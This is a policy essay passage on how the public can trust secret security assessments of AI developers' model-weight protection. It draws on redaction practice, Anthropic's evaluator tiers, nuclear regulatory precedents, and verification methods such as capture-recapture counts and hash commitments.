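In October 2026 Anthropic set out rules that sort outside evaluators into three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

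In the top tier, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the missing information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

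These rules are stricter than those for the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR had begun that assessment before the new arrangement, and McCandlish described the two as separate. Defining the categories of permitted redactions in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a reason for hiding a finding after reading it. An agency could adopt the same rule for a cleared reviewer, for example by limiting redactions to techniques, sources and unrepaired flaws.

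Anthropic's tiers cover only the company's own secrets. The company could not show METR an agency's classified report on Anthropic's network, whatever tier METR was in, unless the agency agreed and the METR staff had clearances.

### Why people redact too much

Officials and company lawyers have an incentive to redact too much. They may lose their jobs for publishing a sentence that helps a thief, but they will rarely hear about a harmless one they deleted, because few readers know what it was. Rules that leave the decision to the person redacting will therefore tend to produce too much secrecy, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

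Readers can encourage disclosure by giving no weight to withheld evidence unless the developer has labelled it properly. A developer with a good test result then has a reason to describe the test as fully as it can. Deadlines also help outsiders check redactions. If a developer promises in a label to publish a passage once it has repaired a flaw, they can later check whether it published the passage and whether the passage needed protection. Readers should be more sceptical of the next redaction from a developer that has repeatedly hidden trivial details.

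### One paragraph, redacted twice

Suppose the restricted annex of the SL4 case contains this invented paragraph about the agency's network test:

> Ten agency staff attacked the network at the Ohio and Oregon data centres from 1 to 12 March 2027, starting from an ordinary employee's account. On the fifth day they got through two of the four layers of security by using a flaw in the firewall software that its maker did not know about. The third layer stopped them before they reached the data cap, so the test is not evidence that the cap works. The developer will replace the firewall software by 30 June.

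A cautious lawyer might publish it like this:

> Ten agency staff attacked the network [REDACTED] from 1 to 12 March 2027 [REDACTED]. The third layer stopped them. [REDACTED]

Every remaining word is true, but the redacted paragraph makes the test look like a clean success. Readers cannot tell how many sites the agency tested or that the testers used a firewall flaw to get in. The words "third layer" are the only hint that they got through the first two. The worst deletion is the sentence about the data cap. It contains no secret, and it would have stopped readers from counting the test as support for the 116-day calculation.

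A better version replaces details with broader facts where it can and labels the rest:

> Ten agency staff attacked the network at two of the five data centres from 1 to 12 March 2027, starting from an ordinary employee's account. They got through some of the four layers of security [A1], but another layer stopped them. They never reached the data cap, so the test is not evidence that the cap works. One serious flaw was still open when the test ended [A2].

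The labels refer to an index at the end of the public case:

| Item | What is missing | Who withheld it, and why | Who has read it | If a reader ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | How the testers got in, and how far | The agency; classified technique | The developer's security chief and a cleared reviewer | The network claim rests on the published design and commercial tests |
| A2 | Details of the flaw and the repair date | The developer; cybersecurity, until repaired | The same two people | Readers should assume that an attacker could use the flaw |

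This version is more useful to readers, though less flattering to the developer. It would also help a thief a little by revealing that a serious flaw existed in March. The developer could reduce this risk by delaying publication until after the repair, as with the attestation letter. Whoever prepares the public file also has to delete the secret words instead of covering them. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence released a report on nuclear submarines in which readers could recover the blacked-out passages by copying them into another document.

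### Harmless facts that combine into a secret

The better version leaves out the repair date, although the date looks harmless. A thief who knew that the developer planned to replace some software by June 30 could look up which suppliers released security updates around then and might work out that the flaw was in the firewall. Intelligence officials call this the mosaic problem. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something secret that they do not reveal separately.

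Numbers are especially easy to combine. Suppose the developer hid the speed of its data cap but published the size of the weights, one terabyte, and the time a theft through one site would take, 116 days. Anyone could divide the size by the time and get about 100 kilobytes a second. To keep the speed secret, the developer would also have to hide the size or the time, or give one of them only as a range. If the time were given as "more than 60 days", readers could still judge whether the staff would have time to notice a theft.

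The facts may also be spread across different documents. An attestation letter might reveal that the agency tested two of the five data centres, a construction permit might show which sites are newest, and a job advertisement might mention old equipment at one site. No single author would see all three documents, so somebody needs to keep a record of everything the developer and the agency have published about the network and check each new document against it.

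The mosaic argument can also justify hiding almost anything, since any fact might combine with another that the reader doesn't know about. An agency that relies on it should have to tell the cleared reviewer which facts would combine and what they would reveal. If the thief could easily get a redacted fact anyway, withholding it mainly keeps it from readers of the safety case.

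## What nuclear regulation shows

Nuclear regulators have judged secret evidence on the public's behalf for decades, so their record is the most obvious precedent for a classified assessment of an AI developer. That record covers both nuclear safety (preventing accidents) and nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage). The security cases are the closer comparison for protecting model weights from theft, though outsiders usually learn less from them.

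### Security plans at British reactors

Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The operator has to write a safety case, and ONR can refuse permission for major steps, such as starting up a reactor, until it accepts the case. Regulations from 2003 also require the operator to have a security plan approved by ONR. A classified government document describes the attackers the operator must plan for. ONR's cleared inspectors can read the whole plan, but the public cannot, because it contains what officials call sensitive nuclear information. A 2001 anti-terrorism law makes it a crime to disclose, deliberately or recklessly, anything that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site.

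ONR reveals most about reactors that have not been built. In a generic design assessment, ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before it is built at a particular site. ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Security* (2024), published without the inspector's name, gives its intermediate judgement on the security of a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. The company's own account, the *Generic Security Report* (2025), has a 134-page public version. Rolls-Royce SMR says it submits its documents to the regulators and removes security-sensitive, export-controlled and proprietary material before publishing them. The regulators can therefore see what the public version leaves out, and readers can compare the company's account with ONR's. But because the company removes security and commercial secrets together, readers can tell which kind is missing only if it labels the gaps.

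A generic design can be this public because it isn't tied to a site, so it can't reveal a site's location, guards or unrepaired defects. An AI developer could likewise submit the security design of a planned data centre to a government agency, and both could publish their assessments before the building holds anything worth stealing. The agency's later test of the finished building could stay secret.

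ONR checks whether operators follow their secret security plans. In 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, for failing to protect sensitive nuclear information on its computer network. The company pleaded guilty to offences committed between 2019 and 2023, including breaches of its approved security plan, and a court fined it £332,500. ONR said it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

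This is probably the nearest nuclear equivalent to a weight-security review. A cleared regulator compared a company's computer defences with a secret plan, and the public learned that the company had fallen short without learning how to break in. But the failure lasted four years, and during that time anyone who assumed the company was following the plan because it had been approved would have been wrong.

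### The defence regulator's missing reports

ONR also licenses Devonport Royal Dockyard, where contractors maintain the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. From 2014 to March 2026, ONR publicly rated the site as needing "enhanced attention", which Navy Lookout's *Devonport nuclear submarine dock upgrades could be accelerated* (2026) describes as effectively special measures. The concerns were ageing facilities, organisational capability and control of work. A regulator can thus publish a bad grade for a military site, give the broad reasons and keep the grade for 12 years without publishing the details.

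The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, an internal watchdog at the Ministry of Defence, covers the parts of the submarine and nuclear weapon programmes that are exempt from ordinary safety law. The ministry released the regulator's annual reports under freedom-of-information law for ten years, but stopped in 2017. The Ferret's *‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps* counted 86 "regulatory risks" in the reports for 2005 to 2015, 13 of them high priority. In the 2014–15 report, the regulator called the lack of skilled staff the principal threat to nuclear safety.

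The ministry's reasons are unusually well documented. In reply to a 2018 request, it released part of the advice that its senior nuclear official, Julian Kelly, gave the defence secretary on September 25, 2017 (Ministry of Defence, 2023). Kelly made three main arguments for withholding the reports. First, hostile intelligence services could combine harmless-looking facts into a secret. Second, the regulators would be more candid with ministers if they did not have to write for the public. Third, the public or Parliament might misinterpret an "inevitable incomplete picture", which could make Britain's nuclear deterrent less credible. The third argument is the weakest, since withholding the reports makes the picture less complete.

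Peter Burt, a researcher and campaigner, challenged the decision before the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom-of-information disputes and could read the withheld reports. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2018) rejected the candour argument. The ministry had released earlier reports with few or no redactions, and the regulator had apparently not become less frank. Other regulators had also published criticism of the ministry without becoming less frank. This is useful evidence for AI, where an agency might argue that its testers will write honestly only if nobody outside can read their reports.

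The Commissioner accepted the national security argument, but only "by a relatively narrow margin". She thought there was a very strong case for disclosure whether or not the reports contained safety concerns. She put part of her reasoning in a confidential annex that only the ministry received, so Burt could not read the reports or her full reasons for letting the ministry withhold them.

Both sides appealed, and the ministry dropped the candour argument. The First-tier Tribunal heard the case in December 2019, partly in closed sessions that Burt could not attend, and ruled for the ministry. Its judgment, *Ministry of Defence;Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021), appeared 19 months after the hearing. 5 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers that summarised the judgment, guessed that security checks had caused some of the delay, while The Ferret blamed the pandemic.

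Judge Chris Hughes compared the ministry to any business that shows confidential information to its regulator. He also thought circumstances had changed, because Russia had become more aggressive and the newer reports would cover the planned Dreadnought submarines, about which foreign states knew less than about the old ones. He had heard no evidence that a hostile state had used the earlier reports, but he expected such states to collect every new piece of information. His point about the new submarines is a good one, since a first report on a new design may reveal much more than a tenth report on an old one. The same would be true of a first report on a laboratory's newest secure cluster.

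But the ministry had withheld the 2015–16 report in full until shortly before the hearing, when it released four pages. According to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*, these pages showed that the regulator did not have enough staff to complete all its "essential tasks". In terms of the five premises, withholding the report had also denied readers a warning about the regulator's competence, though disclosing the staff shortage would not obviously have helped anyone attack a submarine.

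*MoD keeps Trident's official safety assessments secret* (Edwards, 2018) reports that the Ministry of Defence refused to release even the regulator's annual safety ratings. In answer to a parliamentary question, the ministry gave only a general assurance that its nuclear programme achieves the required standards and that "Nuclear safety has not been compromised". Kelly's advice in 2017 had already contained almost the same words. The assurance may well be true, but officials had it ready when they recommended withholding the reports. They would probably have offered it in most circumstances, so it is close to neutral as evidence of safety.

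By contrast, the ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2010) records that the Commissioner upheld most of the ministry's redactions in several reports on the safety of nuclear weapons. Readers could at least see the redacted reports.

The secrecy may change again. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) sets out a plan to merge the defence regulator into ONR behind a "firewall for critical national security", and ministers want to complete the wider reforms by the end of 2027. ONR had privately told the ministry that it disagreed with the decision to stop publishing the reports, so the merger would give responsibility for defence safety to an organisation that had favoured more openness. It is unclear whether the firewall would let ONR act on that view. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which proposed the merger, also called for a new commission to hear major disputes in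 public, "subject to national security".

### Mock attacks on American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil reactors and tells their owners which attackers they must be able to defeat. It calls its description of these attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics the design basis threat. NRC regulations describe the attackers in general terms, for example as well-trained people who may have inside help, but the number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. RAND, by contrast, published the size, time and budget of each class of attacker for AI. Readers of an SL4 claim therefore know more about the assumed attacker than people who live near a reactor do, although no regulator has required a laboratory to defend against that attacker.

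The NRC tests each site's defences every three years with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force with simulated weapons tries to get past the plant's guards. NRC inspectors first walk round the site, study the guards' positions and try out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they then design scenarios to exploit suspected weaknesses. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second shift of guards protects the real plant during the exercise.

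The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the 2025 results for 17 security inspections at power plants and one at a plant that processes weapons-grade nuclear material. Three exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a government shutdown, leaving 33.

| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
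| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Problems with the exercise made the result impossible to judge | 0 |

The public does not learn which plants had the two ineffective results or how the attackers won. The NRC puts these details in a non-public enclosure for Congress, and the law also provides for a classified version if needed, as the NRC (2026) explained in its covering letter. Outsiders can still see from the published table how often plants fail, whether the rate is changing and how many tests it is based on, which is far more than they would learn from a statement that inspections took place. An agency that tested several AI developers could publish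 the same kind of table without naming any of them.

The NRC's summary grades are much less informative than the counts. It sorts security findings by colour, from green for "very low" significance to red for high. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, and all of them led to green findings. Someone who saw only the colours could not distinguish a plant whose guards had failed a mock attack from one with a minor lapse. (The NRC also grades some violations by "severity level", and its SL IV is the mildest kind, which has nothing to do with RAND's SL4.)

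The exercises are a small part of the programme. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025, which produced 64 findings, about half as many as in 2024. It attributed the drop partly to better results in several areas and partly to changes in how it inspects. At power plants, 41 of the 61 findings came from cybersecurity inspections, which are the closest match to weight security. The NRC expects this number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found that the guidance for these inspections lacked clarity. Readers who cannot see the findings can still see that somebody independent is checking the inspectors, and can use the audit to discount the results a little.

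#### From 27 failures to self-testing

Nuclear plants used to do much worse in mock attacks. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had succeeded at 27 of those 57 (47 percent), even though the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC.

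By Lyman's account, the industry was embarrassed and pushed the NRC to end the programme that summer. The head of the test team, a former Navy SEAL named David Orrik, formally objected. His and other staff's efforts had no effect until dissenters leaked their concerns to the press and the NRC reinstated the tests. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made this politically difficult, and in 2005 Congress required the NRC to conduct exercises at least every three years. Lyman puts the failure rate since then at about five to ten percent of plants a year.

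Nearly half the plants failed the early tests, so the tests could clearly find weaknesses, which is a good reason to take the later results seriously. When the secret programme produced bad news, internal objections were not enough to save it, and it survived because of publicity.

The NRC has now largely adopted the industry's old proposal. On April 2, 2026, the commissioners decided that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will switch to observing a single exercise run by the plant's owner (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). They also allowed owners a larger role in designing the scenarios before then. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will phase out the exercises it leads by 2028.

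The NRC's staff had wanted to keep two exercises per inspection, but the commissioners chose one. According to King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, the staff thought a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one narrow line of attack. King's wider proposals would cut the hours inspectors spend on routine security inspections by about half. The industry is also developing a scoring method to limit how many features of the design basis threat an exercise can include at once. The staff would evaluate the method before adopting it.

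The NRC argues that merging its many inspection procedures helps inspectors judge how a plant performs. The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. Lyman considers the plan legally dubious because, under the 2005 law, the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations and must mitigate conflicts of interest. The NRC could reply that watching closely is a way of conducting an evaluation, but the conflict-of-interest requirement is harder to meet when the plant's owner runs the exercise.

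If the NRC reports in 2030 that no plant failed, that will be weaker evidence than the same report would have been in 2020, because a plant's owner has less reason than the NRC to choose the attack most likely to succeed. The commissioners also want to describe results in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, so the NRC might stop publishing a count of failures. A similar change could happen at an agency that tests AI developers. Readers would need to know who designed the attack each year, because the test could become easier while the wording of a favourable result stayed the same.

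### The spent-fuel study

Reactor operators store used fuel in deep pools of water. After 2001, independent researchers warned that terrorists might drain a pool and start a fire that released large amounts of radioactive material. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to investigate. Expert committee members with security clearances read secret analyses and delivered a classified report in July 2004.

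The public version did not appear until April 2005, after the Academies and the NRC had disagreed for months about what it could include. In March 2005, while the committee's report was still secret, the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, sent Congress an unclassified response that criticised some of the report's conclusions as lacking a sound technical basis. Readers could therefore see the NRC's rebuttal but not the report itself. The Academies objected that the NRC's account was misleading, but they could not publish the passages that would have shown how.

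The public report stated that it contained all the findings and recommendations of the classified one, some slightly reworded, and that the Academies had removed information terrorists might exploit. The committee concluded that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and could in some circumstances cause a fire. It recommended that operators surround hotter fuel assemblies with cooler ones and consider installing water sprays. Readers could understand the danger and the remedy without learning where a pool was vulnerable.

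This was a good result for the public, and it depended on an organisation that could argue with the NRC. The Academies had scientific standing, a request from Congress and their own publication to defend. A single cleared professor would have found it much harder to hold out for nine months. Diaz's response also shows why an agency should not be free to publish its criticism of a report before the report is published.

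Secrecy affected the committee's work as well as its text. The members wrote that they could not examine several important issues because they did not get the information they needed from the NRC or ran out of time. They recommended that someone independent of the NRC and the industry examine security measures at the plants. They also found that restrictions on sharing information were slowing repairs, because plant operators and the makers of storage casks could not see analyses of their own vulnerabilities. An AI developer could be in the same position if an agency found a weakness in a chip and did not tell the chip's maker.

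### Secret evidence in a licensing dispute

When the owner of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant applied to store used fuel in dry casks on the site, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that had opposed the plant for decades, argued that the NRC had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC refused, partly because it could not discuss such an attack in a public process. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not dismiss the subject entirely, and that security concerns did not excuse it from doing the analysis.

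The NRC's staff then wrote the analysis, concluding in 2007 that even a severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than five rem of radiation, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker. They kept the attack scenarios secret. The group thought the staff had left out more damaging attacks and asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the evidence after getting clearance. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the same court upheld that decision. It held that environmental law gave the group no right to secret evidence, following the Supreme Court's ruling on the Navy's magazines in Hawaii.

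The group had won a legal duty to produce an assessment but could not test the result. "Less than five rem" is a precise and reassuring figure, but it depends almost entirely on which attacks the staff considered plausible. An agency could leave readers of an AI safety case in the same position by publishing a security level and hiding the attacks it tried.

The NRC had been more flexible in 1977, during the plant's original licensing, when its judges ruled that the same group could see relevant parts of the security plan under a protective order if it had a qualified expert. That request concerned a company's plan, while the later one concerned the government's own analysis. But the 1977 ruling shows that a regulator can let opponents examine a secret plan under supervision, giving them a role similar to that of special advocates in British courts.

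### A watchdog that can only recommend

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Congress created it in 1988, after years of serious safety problems there. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from one party. Members and staff can read classified documents and visit the sites, and some staff work there permanently.

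The board cannot license a facility, fine anyone or shut anything down. Its main power is to send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which it publishes unless the text is classified. The secretary must publicly accept or reject the recommendation and give reasons for any rejection. In 2009, for example, the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the plutonium plant in Los Alamos could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation, which had given the public a dose estimate based on evidence from a secret weapons site.

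A board for AI similar to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could read classified assessments of laboratories and publish recommendations to the agency or the developer. It would suit a country that did not want to license AI, because publicity would partly replace legal force. It would still need a guaranteed right to see the evidence. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the nuclear board's access to information and sites, and Congress had to strengthen that board's legal rights the following year. An AI board would also need oversight. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers both the NRC and the nuclear board.

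The board is a less useful precedent for security. Its job is to protect the public from accidents at the sites, and the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves. It has no general duty to assess whether intruders could get in. The Department of Energy's own inspectors do that, and most of their security reports are secret. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The site had a reputation as one of the most secure in the country. The department's inspector general then found broken cameras, ignored alarms and "troubling displays of ineptitude". Before the break-in, outsiders had no public warnings like the board's about Los Alamos that might have led them to doubt Y-12's reputation.

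### Three powers that AI oversight mostly lacks

Nuclear regulators can refuse a licence, specify the kind of attacker a site must be able to defeat, and inspect the site for as long as it operates. The table compares the NRC's powers with the federal government's known powers over the security of AI laboratories.

| Power | The NRC at a reactor | The federal government at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
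| Refuse permission | No reactor runs without a licence, and the NRC can order a shutdown | No licence exists, and Executive Order 14409 does not authorise one |
| Set the attacker | The design basis threat is binding | RAND's classes are voluntary |
| Inspect | Resident inspectors work at every plant, and specialists visit regularly | Inspectors generally need the developer's consent |
| Stage an attack | Every three years, by law | Only if the developer agrees |

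The reported blocks on model launches in 2026 suggest that the government can sometimes stop a developer from launching a model even without a licensing system. But those blocks concerned what the models could do, and officials lifted them after private assurances. The European Commission has more formal power. It can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market and fine the developer for refusing. It does not license models in advance, and it has not specified which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

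The NRC's powers make nuclear secrecy easier to accept. If it would shut down a badly defended plant, outsiders can treat the fact that a plant is running as some evidence that it is adequately defended. An AI laboratory's continued operation provides no such reassurance, because the laboratory can keep operating whatever a secret assessment finds. The NRC's binding design basis threat also settles much of an assessment's scope by defining the attacker that every reactor must defend against. When the NRC reports an effective exercise, the test used that attacker, whereas an AI developer could choose a weaker one for its own test and report a pass.

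How much the public can infer from a reactor's continued operation depends on how readily the regulator uses its powers. None of the NRC's security findings in 2025 ranked above green, the lowest grade on its colour scale, and no plant has received a higher grade for failing a mock attack since at least 2018. Continued operation is therefore good evidence that a reactor's security is not disastrous, but only weak evidence that its guards would defeat an attack.

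Continuous inspection can also fail. In March 2007 the NRC received a warning that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It passed the warning to the plant's owner, which found nothing to support it. That September a television station broadcast a guard's video of colleagues asleep. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant throughout. The guard's video provided better evidence than the formal system did, which is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI laboratories as well.

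Regulatory powers alone do not make secrecy trustworthy, and an institution can earn trust without having all of them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect sites but cannot refuse a licence or define the attacker that sites must defend against, yet it gives outsiders useful evidence because it is independent and publishes regularly. Britain's defence nuclear safety regulator sits inside the ministry that runs the programme, and its authority gave outsiders little assurance once the ministry stopped releasing the regulator's reports. The Sellafield prosecution needed both legal power and a public court. In nuclear regulation, secrecy has worked best where an independent body had full access and had to publish at least some information.

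Strong regulatory powers also have drawbacks. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. It wants concise documents that operators own and understand, not ones that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators". An AI developer that needed a licence might similarly write its safety case for the agency's lawyers, which would give public readers a longer document with less argument.

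Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and found that they work less well when any of four elements is weak: leadership and capacity, requirements, verification or enforcement. Their strictest proposal for AI would supply most of what the table lacks. Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce to review security plans, inspect laboratories in person, arrange independent government penetration tests and suspend the operations of developers that did not comply. Its requirements would include protection against nation states. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the most security and to place the greatest burden on the industry. They also describe a voluntary alternative in which developers could get more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting, which would produce more classified assessments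 without any of the powers that help outsiders interpret them.

### Why the precedent is weaker than it looks

Many of the best examples of openness in the nuclear record concern safety. The Los Alamos warning, the "enhanced attention" grade at Devonport and the defence regulator's ten years of reports were all mainly about accidents. Regulators can usually describe an accident risk without making the accident more likely, but describing a security flaw can help attackers exploit it.

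The NRC publishes more about safety problems than about security problems. When inspectors find a serious safety problem at a reactor, the NRC publishes the exact colour of its severity rating and a description of what went wrong. For a serious security problem, it reveals only that the finding was "greater than green" and withholds the details. A proposal for AI that cites nuclear regulation as a model of transparency may therefore be relying on how the NRC discloses safety problems, which does not apply to the security of model weights.

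Nuclear regulators also find out about some failures in ways that AI overseers cannot. Sabotage at a reactor would be obvious. Stealing uranium reduces the operator's stock, and inspectors check the accounts that operators must keep of their nuclear material. The accounts are imperfect, but they give the regulator some chance of discovering that a site it had approved was not secure. Copying model weights removes nothing from the developer's servers. If a foreign state copied them a month after an agency approved the laboratory's defences, the agency could go on believing for years that its assessment had been right.

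## Ways to test an assessment that stays secret

Outsiders may never learn from events whether a secret assessment was right, so they can ask the agency for something other than its findings, such as a count, a score or a release date. Each one tests only some of the five premises, and most work best if the agency agrees to them before it knows what its testers will find.

### Counting the flaws that nobody found

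Two teams of security testers can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the agency's team finds 12 flaws in the developer's network. A second team, working independently, finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the agency's 12. If it also found half of all the flaws in the network, its 10 flaws are half of the total:

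estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

One team found 12 flaws and the other found 10, with 6 on both lists, so together they found 16 different flaws. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 / 6), which leaves about four unseen. The agency can publish these counts without describing any of the flaws. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the two lists.

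| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |

The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the agency missed as one the agency found. This is rarely true because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the network has 30 flaws, and each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 10 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 10 flaws, and the two teams have between six and seven in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 15 flaws, with fewer than two unseen. The actual number unseen is about 17, and almost all of them are hard ones, which a capable state is more likely to find than a criminal gang.

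Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. If neither team knows how to attack AI chips, flaws in the chips do not affect the counts. Teams that trained at the same agency, or that search with the same AI model, will tend to miss the same things. The estimate will be too high if the teams divide up the work, with one concentrating on firewalls and the other on servers, because few flaws will be on both lists. An estimate that is too high is unfair to the developer, but it is safer for everyone else than one that is too low.

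The method mainly tests competence. It could also hint at whether an agency is candid, because leaving flaws off its list to keep them for its own use reduces the overlap. But outsiders could not distinguish this from a difference in skill. Someone with access to both lists, such as a cleared reviewer, also has to decide which entries describe the same flaw. The counts do not show how serious the unseen flaws are, and they provide no estimate if both teams find nothing.

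### Planting flaws for the testers to find

A cleared reviewer could also plant artificial flaws in a copy of the network and see how many the agency's team finds. If the team finds 16 out of 20, its detection rate is 80 percent. If it also finds eight real flaws, that rate suggests there are about 10 in total.

A published detection rate is direct evidence of competence, which outsiders otherwise have to infer from reputation. It also limits how much a clean result should raise a reader's confidence. A team that finds 80 percent of flaws will miss a lone flaw one time in five, so the likelihood ratio of "we found nothing" is at most 5. A reader who starts out 20 percent confident that the network has no such flaw should then be at most 56 percent confident. With a detection rate of 95 percent, the maximum would be 83 percent. But a test with only 20 planted flaws gives an imprecise rate,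 since finding 16 of them is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

In 2015, for example, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department had not meant to publish the result, but those two numbers were enough to show that screening was poor.

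The main weakness is that the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones. A reviewer can plant only the kinds of flaw the reviewer can think of, so a high score is weak evidence that the team would find a technique known only to a foreign intelligence service. A team that knows it is being scored may also work harder than usual. The reviewer, rather than the agency, should publish the score, because the agency benefits from a high one.

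Readers also need to know how often the testers raise false alarms, since a team that reports everything as a flaw would find all 20 planted flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticized Anthropic's early claims about its model Mythos because they included how often outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged sound code. Anthropic has since said that, by November 2, 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws its models reported and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. This figure measures false alarms among the reviewed reports, but not how many flaws the models missed, which planted flaws would measure.

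### Committing to a report before releasing it

If an agency releases its report years later, readers will want to know whether officials have altered it in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment lets them check. It works like this:

1. The agency saves the final report as a file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, the hash.
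3. It publishes the hash, with the date, somewhere it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper.
4. It keeps the report and the salt secret.
5. When it releases the report, it releases the salt too. Anyone can then compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

Changing a single comma in the report produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash or to work backwards from a hash to the report. Without the salt, if the report were a standard form with a few possible verdicts, an outsider could hash each version until one matched and so learn the verdict.

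Anthropic already publishes hashes of undisclosed reports on flaws that its models find in other people's software. Its public ledger had 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each hash covers a file that includes the affected project, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, and readers can download the file once Anthropic reveals the finding. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger marked "withdrawn", so the company can't quietly remove a mistake. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when it computed or published the hash, so only independent copies of the ledger can prove when a hash first appeared.

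A hash proves that a report has not changed, but not that it was true, complete or competent when the agency wrote it, or that the agency will ever release it. An agency could also write a favourable report and an unfavourable one, publish both hashes, and later reveal whichever suited it. A numbered public register with exactly one entry per test would prevent this.

Redaction is a problem because deleting a single word changes the hash. The agency can avoid this by hashing each paragraph separately, with its own salt, and then hashing the list of hashes. It can later release some paragraphs and only the hashes of the others. Readers can then check the published paragraphs and see how many were withheld.

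A hash commitment supports faithful relay and has some value even if the public never sees the report. A cleared reviewer can hash the document the agency provides and confirm that it is the one the agency committed to, not a version prepared for the review. The commitment also supports candour a little, since officials cannot rewrite an embarrassing report after a theft.

### Fixing dates for release and review

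A commitment is much more useful with a release date. Executive Order 13526 requires American officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify information. The date is usually no more than 10 years away, and in most cases it can't be more than 25. A report that draws on several classified sources takes the latest of their dates, so one sensitive paragraph can delay the release of the whole report. Agencies can also exempt some information from release.

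An assessment from 2027 that becomes public in 2037 will show whether the agency's 2027 public statement matched what its testers found, though it will reveal little about the developer's network in 2037. After several such releases, outsiders would have a track record for the agency, which they now lack. Knowing that outsiders will eventually read the assessment may also make testers more careful and candid, and encourage the agency to report their findings accurately. However, the benefit comes late, and the officials responsible may have retired by then.

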